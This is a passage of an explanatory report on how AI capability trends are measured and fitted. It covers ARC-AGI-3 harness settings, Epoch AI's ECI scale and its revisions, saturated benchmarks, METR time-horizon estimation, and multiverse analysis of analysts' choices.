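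OpenAI argued for using the best achievable score in July 2026, before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation reached 175,000 characters. OpenAI had trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products keep that reasoning. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is a strong argument when assessing risk, because people will use the model with these features and a test without them underestimates what it can do.

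ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows a consistent comparison between developers, and that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. If every developer supplies its own harness, a rising score can reflect better models, better harnesses or more effort spent on one test. But a shared harness isn't fully neutral either, because it puts a model that depends on its hidden reasoning at a disadvantage to one that writes good notes.

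Plotting the two kinds of score on one line can distort the trend. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had published. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The apparent gain is 92 points, but with the Standard harness for both it is 55. Using the developer's preferred settings for both would give a gain of about 62 points, from 38.3% to 99.9%, although Sol's figure comes from the public games and Astra's from a restricted set. Both of these gains are very large, but well below 92 points.

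A compiler should prefer like-for-like scores for measuring the slope of a trend, and the best achievable scores for showing what AI can do at a given date. ARC Prize has decided to publish both with clear labels, so readers can choose. If a trend must use the best achievable scores, the older models also need to be rerun with the improved harness. Otherwise only the newest model's score benefits from the harness, even though its predecessors could also have used it.

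The ECI follows the best-achievable approach. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort and the company that hosts the model, provided that the versions have the same name and release date. This captures the upper end of a model's ability. It can also combine results from different settings, so that no single configuration achieves all the scores behind a model's index value. (ARC-AGI-3 isn't among the ECI's 59 benchmarks, so Astra's two results do not affect the index.)

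Taking each model's highest score also favours models with more results, just as private testing of many variants did on Chatbot Arena. A model with six equally good settings gains about 1.3 standard errors on average, or nearly 4 points on a test with a standard error of 3 points. Many older models had no adjustable reasoning effort, so they had fewer chances at a lucky score, which would make the trend slightly too steep. A compiler can check for this by recalculating the series with one fixed setting for each model.

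Settings can affect scores even on a multiple-choice test. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to settings but can't identify which ones, because those who run benchmarks often don't report their prompts. A series that takes one model's score from its developer and the next model's from Epoch AI could show a 10-point change between two equally good models.

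## Handling saturated tests and joining different scales

Suppose a developer's models gain 14 ECI points a year, the recent rate at the frontier, and each model takes ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a curve for this benchmark that relates ECI to score. On that curve, models released every six months, starting at an ECI of 140, would score about 24%, 58%, 86%, 96% and 99%. The gains shrink from 34 percentage points to 3, although the models improve at a constant rate. If the last model's ECI gain had been half or twice as large, its score would still be between 98% and 100%. A flat line at the top of a test therefore can't show whether progress has slowed, stayed constant or sped up.

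A test can also fail to separate models at the bottom of its scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, though GPT-2 is much better. The highest achievable score can also be below 100%. If 6% of a test's questions are unsolvable, scores level off at about 94%.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to end the series while the test still separates the best models. The earlier values stay valid, and the compiler doesn't have to assume anything about how two tests compare. But the series then lacks the most recent period, which readers usually care about most. The compiler also has to leave out the flat part, or progress will appear to slow when it didn't. In the example above, the score rises by 62 points in the first year but averages only 37.5 points a year over both years.

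Another option is to switch to a harder test. Second Thoughts warns that each test measures something different, so researchers can't simply join the scores into one series. Where the tests are most sensitive, one ECI point corresponds to about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 2 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A series that switched from WeirdML to ARC-AGI would show progress in percentage points speeding up 2.6-fold, even if the models kept improving at the same rate on ECI. It is safer to plot the two tests separately and run several models on both.

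A compiler can also report a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours". This keeps the newest model in the series without giving it a precise value that nobody has measured, but the bound can't be treated like an ordinary data point.

The last remedy is to put several tests on one statistical scale, which can produce a long, continuous series but requires more assumptions. METR joins its three collections of tasks by how long each task takes people. Epoch AI joins benchmarks using models that have been tested on more than one.

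### How the ECI joins tests

The ECI predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Capability is the model's ECI, and difficulty is the benchmark's position on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't assume that newer models are better.

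If a model has taken two tests, its scores can be used to place both on the same scale. Suppose both tests have a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. By the formula, X is 10 points above the old test's difficulty and 10 points below the new test's, so the new test is 20 points harder. Model Y has taken only the new test and scores 50%. Y is therefore 10 points more capable than X and should score about 88% on the old test.

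However, linking two tests through a single model makes the results depend heavily on that model's scores. If X had scored 38% on the new test instead of 27%, Y would be only 5 points ahead, and every model known only from the new test would move closer to X by the same amount. Estimating the tests' slopes as well requires several linking models of different strengths. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet.

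### The two fixed points

The formula does not determine the scale. Its predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale with its two anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The raw values published by Ho and colleagues show how the conversion works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw value of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Stretching this gap of 0.84 to 20 points gives:

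ECI = 130 + 20 × (raw value − 1.81) / 0.84

OpenAI's o3 has a raw value of 2.51, which converts to 146.7 on the ECI scale. Epoch AI's later tables give 146.8 and 147.1. The paper's growth rate of 0.55 raw units a year converts to 13.1 ECI points a year, close to the current estimate of 14.

Epoch AI fixes the values of these two models, so they have no error margins. Every other model's margin describes its position relative to these fixed points, so margins tend to be wider for models further from them. In the September 2026 table, GPT-5.1's 90% interval is 2.3 points wide and Claude Fable 5's is 6.4.

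### Extreme scores and the minimum of four

Under the formula, a perfect score would require infinite capability. The probability distribution that Epoch AI uses for random error can't produce exactly 0% or 100% either, so Epoch AI clips all scores to between 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Scores this extreme still provide little information about a model. Taken alone, 99% on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ECI of 167 and 99.9% to an ECI of 178, though on a test of 100 questions those scores differ by less than one question.

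This weakness probably explains Epoch AI's stricter rule for which models receive an ECI score. The rule now in force, from the methodology page of 1 December 2026, requires at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% after normalization. The 2025 paper excluded models with three or fewer benchmarks but set no condition on their scores, so the stricter rule is newer than the paper. Epoch AI's *FAQ*, as it stood on 17 June 2026, required at least four results without mentioning a score range. Epoch AI gives no start date for the stricter rule, but it probably arrived between June and December 2026, unless the *FAQ* omitted the detail.

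A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. But a new model with eight results, five of them above 90%, would qualify under the older rule but not the newer one. Strong models will often be excluded this way when many tests are saturated. A compiler who finds a prominent release missing from the ECI can check how many of its scores fall in the middle range.

### Which test can still separate two strong models

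ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. The table shows the scores the formula predicts for two pairs of models, with the models in each pair 2 ECI points apart.

| Model's ECI | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| 147 | 58.3% | 53.2% |
| 165 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 167 | 98.9% | 84.9% |

ARC-AGI separates the weaker pair better, with a gap of 10 percentage points compared with 4 on WeirdML. The stronger pair differs by only half a point on ARC-AGI, or one question in 200, so a single faulty question could reverse their order. WeirdML can still separate these two models, with a gap of about 2.2 points.

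Even so, one WeirdML result for each model wouldn't reliably show which is better. In Epoch AI's model of random error, scores vary most around 50% and less towards either end. If scores typically vary by 5 points in the middle of both tests, they vary by 3.7 points at this level on WeirdML and by 1.1 on ARC-AGI. The gap between the two models is then smaller than the typical error on both tests, and WeirdML is only slightly more informative. Its main advantage is that a few faulty or leaked questions are less likely to cancel out the difference. The ECI can tell such models apart more reliably only by combining results from many tests.

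### Why past values change

Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 153.99 in an edition with models up to December 2025 and 153.06 in the September 2026 edition. Other values also changed.

| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.80 | 126.19 | +0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.45 | 142.99 | +2.54 |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 150.25 | 149.63 | −0.62 |
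| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |

Such revisions are unavoidable when the scale comes from one joint fit. A new result can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope, and through them the ECI of every model that took it. A change in the raw value of a model used as a fixed point can also shift other models' scores. If new data raised GPT-5's raw value from 2.65 to 2.70 and left the others unchanged, o3 would drop from 146.7 to 145.7, because the 20 ECI points between the two fixed models would cover a larger raw gap. Epoch AI could freeze the old values, but they would no longer be on the same scale as new ones. The method has also changed from the least-squares fit in the 2025 paper to the Bayesian fit Epoch AI now uses, which gives a range of plausible values for each model.

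Most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty. Gemini 3 Pro's interval was 151.5 to 158.4 in the earlier edition and 151.3 to 155.1 in the later one, so the additional data mainly made the estimate more precise.

Over short periods, however, a small revision can greatly change a growth rate. Gemini 3 Pro came out 103 days after GPT-5. Between the two, the ECI rose by 14.1 points a year in the earlier edition and by 10.8 in the later one. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Gemini 3 Pro, the rate changes only from 10.5 to 10.0.

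Revisions can also change which models set a record. In a series without Pro variants, GPT-5.1 sets a record in the earlier edition, just above GPT-5, but not in the later one. GPT-5.2 ranks below Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier edition and above it in the later one.

Adding only the newest models to an old chart mixes scores from two editions. The gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is 4.5 points if the first score comes from the earlier edition and the second from the later one, but 3.2 points if both come from the later edition. The compiler should download the whole series again at each update and keep the old file, so that readers can see how much of a change comes from revisions.

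### Whether "twice as fast" has a fixed meaning

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, so in theory a 10-point gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A slope of 14 points a year means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI thinks a change in the slope does indicate faster or slower progress. It also says that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI.

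The main objection is that the data support the order of the models much better than the distances between them, which depend on the assumed curve. A rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88% because the curve is logistic, and Epoch AI uses the same curve for every benchmark, varying only the difficulty and slope. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and keep nearly the same ranking but give different distances. A claim such as "twice as fast" would then depend partly on the chosen formula.

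The choice of scale can change how much progress appears to speed up. Suppose the frontier starts at a time horizon of one hour, then gains 10 ECI points in one year and 20 in the next. At roughly five ECI points per doubling, the horizon rises to 4 hours and then to 64. Progress in the second year is twice as fast in ECI points but 20 times as fast in hours gained (60 compared with 3). The benchmark data can't determine which figure better reflects the models' capability.

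Defenders of the scale can argue that its curve isn't arbitrary, because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve as training compute grows and over time. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' method explains 81% of the variation on average. A different curve would also completely remove a clear break in the trend only if it bent at just the right level.

The best-known break in the trend may come partly from the tests. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and considers this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. But many of the benchmarks introduced around then tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the reasoning models released in the same period. METR's suite also shifts from very short tasks to longer, multi-step ones at about the level models had reached by 2024.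 If these tests separate reasoning models more sharply than the assumed curve allows, they could account for part of the acceleration in both measures. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would be. Epoch AI's method estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which can correct for some of this, but only if the assumed curve is right.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 uses a scale of the same type. The Indian Express quotes the report's interpretation that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". An assessment can report that the models gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast, but it shouldn't claim that gains in their usefulness, or research progress, sped up by the same factor.

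Time lags are safer because they depend only on the order of the models. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scores 157.3 and came out on 16 July 2026. GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156.2 on 5 February. Kimi K3 thus passed that level just over five months later, and this would be true on any scale that ranks the two models the same way. (Their intervals overlap, so even the order is uncertain.)

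### Four skills in place of one

A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The problem is greater if the scale includes people. Most people solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on expert science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern.

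A 2026 proposal would estimate four skills for each model: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and answering the kind of questions found in older benchmarks. A version of the index built this way predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. It also suggests that one overall comparison with people can be misleading, because the best models are ahead of every human group on the science axis while human experts are still ahead on abstract puzzles.

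But there is too little data to estimate four skills reliably. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six results. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of skills until the modellers added further assumptions, including that each release in a model family is probably better than the one before it. That assumption is reasonable for filling gaps when comparing current models, but in a trend series it builds some progress into the estimates. The data also can't show recent progress in the skill that older question-answering tests measure, because nobody has run the current frontier models on the tests that define it most clearly.

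For a long trend, the single index is still the better choice, as long as the compiler describes it as general benchmark performance. The four skills are more useful for checking whether a recent gain is broad or comes mainly from one area, such as agentic coding.

### METR's ceiling

METR's time horizon test became saturated in 2026. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and harder ones it can't, so that the results bracket its ability. METR had too few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't solve, and the interval for the model's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

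For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR introduced its warning about values above 16 hours with this model's result on 8 May 2026, and the warning was still in place on 13 August.

A chart should show a value above the 16-hour ceiling as an arrow pointing up from 16 hours, with its interval, rather than as an ordinary dot. Plotting several such models as dots at 16 hours creates the same false plateau as scores on a saturated test. Leaving them out also distorts the trend, because it removes the strongest models. A fitted trend should treat each of these models as what statisticians call a censored observation, which counts against a line that passes below 16 hours on the model's date but does not pull down a line that passes above.

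Suppose a model released a year earlier had a time horizon of 4 hours. The doubling time is six months if the new model's horizon is exactly 16 hours, and just over three months if it is 55 hours. The compiler can therefore report a doubling time of "six months or less". This is only a best estimate, because at the lower end of METR's interval, 8.5 hours, the doubling time would be 11 months.

Another option is the 80% time horizon, which METR publishes alongside the 50% one. For the same model it is shorter, so it reaches the ceiling later. METR finds very similar trends for the two. However, requiring a higher success rate gives more weight to occasional failures on short tasks, including failures caused by faulty tasks. This is one reason METR gives for not reporting a 99% horizon.

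Newsroom America reports that METR's November update includes far longer tasks, which have probably raised the ceiling. A series that combines a value from the new tasks with a lower bound from the old ones needs a label. If METR has retested Mythos Preview, the compiler can replace "at least 16 hours" with the new estimate and should take the other models' values from the same edition. Otherwise, the compiler should keep the lower bound.

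Longer tasks also make it more important to check whether the time a task takes humans is still a good guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian found that, on a logarithmic scale of human time, the relationship is close to linear except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat, but few of the 228 tasks analyzed were very long. Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has an appendix on time horizon diagnostics.

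## Fitting a line to past data

A growth rate for past years involves no projection, but it is still an estimate, because nobody can observe a doubling time directly. METR's doubling time comes from two fits, first a curve that gives each model's time horizon and then a line through many models' horizons plotted against release date. As Fithian points out, the curves for individual models don't use release dates, so METR's method doesn't build exponential growth into the horizon values. Choices in the first fit mostly affect the values of the newest models, while choices in the second can greatly change the growth rate.

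### From test results to a time horizon

METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task falls along an S-shaped curve as the task gets longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, because a task with t = h has a success probability of 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β.

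The same formula gives the 80% time horizon:

0.8 = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

(t / h)^β = 1 / 0.8 − 1 = 0.25

t = h × 0.25^(1/β)

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a shallower slope it is a much smaller fraction. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its slope is:

β = ln 4 / ln(719 / 70) = 1.386 / 2.329 ≈ 0.6

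This slope is for natural logarithms. Fithian writes METR's formula with base-2 logarithms, which would make the slope of the same curve about 0.41. Putting 0.41 into the formula above gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes instead of 70.

METR (2026) warns that the two horizons are not fully independent estimates, since both come from the same two parameters. If a model does better on very long tasks, its fitted curve can become shallower and its 80% horizon can fall, even though it did no worse on short tasks.

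### Why solving more short tasks can lower the horizon

In its March 2026 note, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR fits the curve by choosing the h and β that make the observed results most probable, so an unexpected failure counts far more than an expected one. The penalty for a failure is −ln(predicted chance of failure), which is 0.7 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success but 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails easy tasks, and predicting less success on short tasks reduces the large penalties for these failures. The curve has to become shallower to do that while still matching the results on medium tasks, which also raises its predictions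 for long tasks.

The table compares the two curves, taking the new 80% horizon as 130 minutes.

| Task length | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, all tasks under 15 minutes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 6 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 28% |

The curves cross at about six hours. The steeper one is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this experiment. METR attributes this to the model being closest to the edge of the task suite, which has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve.

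METR also found that dropping tasks of 1 to 30 seconds changes time horizons by less than 10%, so the failures that matter are probably on tasks between 30 seconds and 15 minutes. This would fit Fithian's finding that a 2-minute task is almost as difficult for AI as a 30-minute one.

### The corrected mistake and other curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained a mistake that also made the curves too shallow. It included regularisation, a penalty on extreme parameter values, which in this case grew with the square of the slope. According to METR, this tended to make the 50% horizons of strong models too long and those of weak models too short, and it generally lowered 80% horizons. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or about 42 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

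The growth rate was nearly the same after the correction, but METR had also added newer models by then, which may have offset some of the correction's effect. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives METR's fitted doubling times from a later file with 26 models as about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023, compared with 196 and 131 in January.

METR then tried other ways of fitting the success curve. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, for example by capping the predicted chance of success at 99.5%. Others gave all models the same slope, reduced the influence of surprising results, or followed the average success rate at each task length without assuming a formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for most other models changed less than those for Opus 4.6.

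METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it, and the version with one shared slope predicted best. Fithian also found that this version beat METR's standard method, on all but one of 12 measures. The shared-slope version gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, 30% below the published value, so the published value is not the best-supported one.

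However, a shared slope makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two trends must have the same doubling time. Their agreement would then be no evidence that the trend is sound.

Fithian's recomputation goes further and uses one flexible difficulty curve shared by all models. METR had tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model. METR explained in its January note on limitations that it kept the simple formula because the suite had too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, the method needed to be easy to understand, and one full analysis already took about 300,000 fits.

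The choice of formula may matter less when a test has enough difficult questions. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two curves rank models similarly on that set of mathematics problems and give time horizons of the same order of magnitude.

### Noise in the human times

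These fits all treat the human time for each task as exact, but METR has no usable timing for 29% of the tasks and relies on estimates for them. By comparing repeated timings of the same tasks, METR found that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about 3 of the true value. For estimates, the factor is about 4. Averaging three successful timings narrows the margin to a factor of about 1.8.

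Random errors in task lengths can still bias the results. The tasks with the longest recorded times will include many whose times are too high. If METR lists an 8-hour task at 16 hours, a model that solves it gets credit for a 16-hour task. This raises the 50% horizon for models whose horizon is near the length of the suite's longest tasks. The 80% horizon, however, tends to be too low, because some tasks listed as short are actually longer, and models unexpectedly fail them.

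In one of two tests of the size of this bias, METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks can't fully explain the high values.

The second method, SIMEX, adds more random error to the task lengths, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to what the horizons would be if the task lengths had no error. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The uncorrected values, except METR's standard one, were worked out from the percentage changes in METR's note.

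| Success curve | 50% horizon before correction | 50% horizon after correction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Same slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The four methods differ by 3.6 hours before the correction but by only about an hour after it. Much of the disagreement between curves may therefore come from how they respond to errors in the human times. But the correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as it believes the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR roughly estimates that removing the existing error would lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

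Noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would mainly flatten the latest part of the trend. The 36% drop for Opus 4.6 under the standard curve equals 0.64 of a doubling, or 84 days of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. This drop is compatible with the stable doubling times in ErnestScribbler's recalculation, because a long trend depends on many models besides the newest.

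*Think Fast* (2026) shows the same stability for a separate measure, the time horizons of models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. Changing how the calculation represents errors in the human times moved the doubling time only from 373 to 368 days. But both estimates had intervals from about 170 to 700 days, so the growth rate remained poorly known.

### From many time horizons to one growth rate

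For the second fit, the analyst plots the logarithm of each time horizon against the model's release date. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the usual method, ordinary least squares, to METR's data. This finds the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance to the points, and the doubling time follows from its slope:

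doubling time = ln 2 / daily increase in ln(time horizon)

Fitting a straight line on a log scale, which assumes exponential growth, is also a choice. METR prefers it because linear and hyperbolic growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much worse, though other alternatives exist.

In an ordinary least squares fit, a model released far from the average date has more influence on the slope than one released near it. The table shows the size of this effect for the seven models that METR's January release note compares across its two editions. Each refit uses the new values and changes one model's time horizon.

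| Change to the data | Doubling time, seven models since March 2023 | Doubling time, only the five from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 days | 118 days |
| First GPT-4 doubled | 155 days | – |
| o3 doubled | 135 days | 141 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 doubled | 130 days | 84 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 halved | 147 days | 200 days |

METR's estimate of a single model's time horizon usually has a margin of error of a factor of two. An error of that size in Opus 4.5's horizon alone could put the doubling time for 2025 anywhere from 84 to 200 days, but it would change the longer trend's doubling time by less than ten days. Errors in the early models affect the longer trend more. Doubling the first GPT-4's horizon changes the longer trend's doubling time far more than doubling o3's, because o3 is closer to the average date of the models in the fit.

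Uneven release dates have a similar effect. Five of the seven models came out within nine months, while more than 15 months separate the second GPT-4 version from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2025 models add many points to the chart, which can make the trend look better supported, but they help pin down the long-run growth rate little more than one well-measured value near the end would.

An unweighted fit also ignores how precisely each horizon is known. Opus 4.6's interval covers 3.7 doublings, compared with 1.4 for o3. Weighting the models by precision would give Opus 4.6 only about 15% of o3's weight. This would limit the effect of a badly measured new model, but the trend would also respond more slowly to a real acceleration. Weights based on each model's own interval are not ideal either, because the models took largely the same tasks and so their errors are correlated. Running the fit with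 and without weights shows whether the result depends heavily on the newest model.

METR's trend follows record-setting models. METR counts 17 of these among the 33 models in its old edition and 11 among the 14 it re-estimated for the new one. Leaving out models that trailed the frontier may change little. Among the seven models, Claude Opus 4 came out after o3 but had a shorter horizon, and dropping it changes the doubling time only from 138 to 137 days.

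Luck in record scores is a bigger concern because it would inflate later records more than earlier ones, rather than raising them all equally and leaving the slope unchanged. Scores have become more uncertain as models approach the top of METR's suite, and developers now release models more often, so there are more chances for a high score by luck. Both would make a trend line fitted to the records slightly too steep.

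### Choosing the start year

The start year can change the estimated growth rate more than any of the choices above. In METR's January 2026 edition, the doubling time is 196 days when the data starts in 2019, 131 days when it starts in 2023 and 89 days when it starts in 2024.

Even moving the start by a few months can change the doubling time. The GPT-4 versions of March and November 2023 have almost the same time horizon, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Yet the average doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.5 is 151 days from the March version and 116 days from the November version. The total gain is nearly identical, but the later start leaves out almost eight months in which the measured horizon hardly grew.

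The faster recent growth is probably not just a result of where the line begins. If growth had been steady since 2019, starting the line later would make the estimated doubling time noisier but not consistently shorter. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. That suggestion relied on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, but later models have strengthened it.

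The size of the speed-up is much less certain. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none for the period since 2024. All three estimates also include every model from 2024 onwards, so the steady fall from 196 to 89 days is not three separate pieces of evidence. An analyst who chooses the start year after looking at the chart can easily exaggerate the acceleration by starting just after a slow period.

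Starting in 2019 makes the estimate depend more on old models with very short horizons. In its January note, METR argues that the trend is about the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. Calculating the doubling time from only GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gives 163 days in the first case and 196 in the second. A line fitted to all the models would change less, because GPT-2 is only one of many points, but the difference shows that very early values can matter too.

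The right start year depends on the question. A long series is better for describing progress since the first large language models, and a recent one is better for describing the current pace. If an assessment relies only on the recent rate, it should give a reason for the start date, such as the arrival of a new training method, and also report the long-run rate.

### What METR's intervals cover

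METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its own data and refits each model's curve.

The choice of tasks matters more than the number of runs, partly because repeated runs on the same task often produce the same result. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would add little information about the first two thirds, whereas more tasks would add a lot. In an interview with Lee, METR's Joel Becker recalled an estimate of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, probably from before the March correction. He said adding or removing a single task could have changed it to about 8 or 20 hours.

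METR judges overall that reasonable analysis choices mostly leave the results inside these wide intervals, and that the set of tasks is the larger source of uncertainty. The evidence for Opus 4.6 supports this, since all the values in the table of success curves fall within its interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR applied the noise correction and used only private tasks, the four methods gave between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, just above the lower end of that interval.

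The interval includes all the reasonable values, which gives limited reassurance, but an assessment shouldn't assume that the published value lies in the middle of them. Most of the alternatives METR tested in March lower the 50% horizon. If the errors were purely random, about as many should raise it. Some choices do raise it, such as ErnestScribbler's adjustment for failed human attempts.

METR's intervals don't account for the choice of success curve, errors in the human times, or the method for combining several timings into one task length. METR uses the geometric mean. Using the arithmetic mean would make the average task length about 25% longer, while testing faster people would make it shorter. Neither change would affect the growth rate if it changed every task's length by the same percentage.

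For the doubling time, the intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from choosing a start year and which models to include. The interval of 107–161 days for the period since 2023 therefore doesn't account for how the estimate might change with a different start year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses a different kind of interval, calculated from the regression slope alone. These intervals reflect how closely the published time horizons follow a line, and they treat each horizon as exact. If the points lie close to the line, such an interval can be narrow even when every time horizon is uncertain by a factor of two.

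## Testing how far agreement about the past holds

Analysts usually test the choices behind a trend one at a time, but the choices also combine. Two possible start dates, two ways of treating Pro variants and two editions of the data produce eight growth rates, and a published chart normally shows one of them.

Steegen et al. (2016) point out that researchers partly construct their data when they exclude, combine and classify observations. One set of raw observations can therefore produce many datasets, each with its own result. A multiverse analysis, which Steegen et al. proposed for psychology, calculates all of these results.

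Steegen et al. tried this on a published finding that women's religiosity varied with fertility, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original analysis gave a p-value of 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05. They listed five choices in that analysis, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman "dating or involved with only one partner" counts as single. The options made 180 combinations, or 120 without the inconsistent ones. Of those 120, 7 gave a significant result. In a second, larger study, 88 of 210 combinations did.

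Sorting the results by choice also shows which choices matter. In the second study, the result depended mostly on the definitions of "single" and "fertile", while the rules for excluding participants made little difference. A clearer question about relationships would have removed one choice and cut the combinations to 40 and 70. Fixing the analysis in advance would not have helped in the same way, because the researchers would still have reported only one combination.

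*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) presents a closely related method. The analyst identifies the justified specifications, plots all their results to show which decisions matter, and then runs a statistical test on the whole set. Of three published findings the paper examined this way, one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all. According to FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis*, the method differs from a multiverse analysis mainly in the type of plot and the use of statistical tests.

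In a many-analysts study, several teams separately answer the same question with the same data, so the options for analysing it don't all come from one person. Epoch AI's repeated analyses of the ECI are a weak substitute because one organisation made the choices each time.

### Good and bad specifications in one grid

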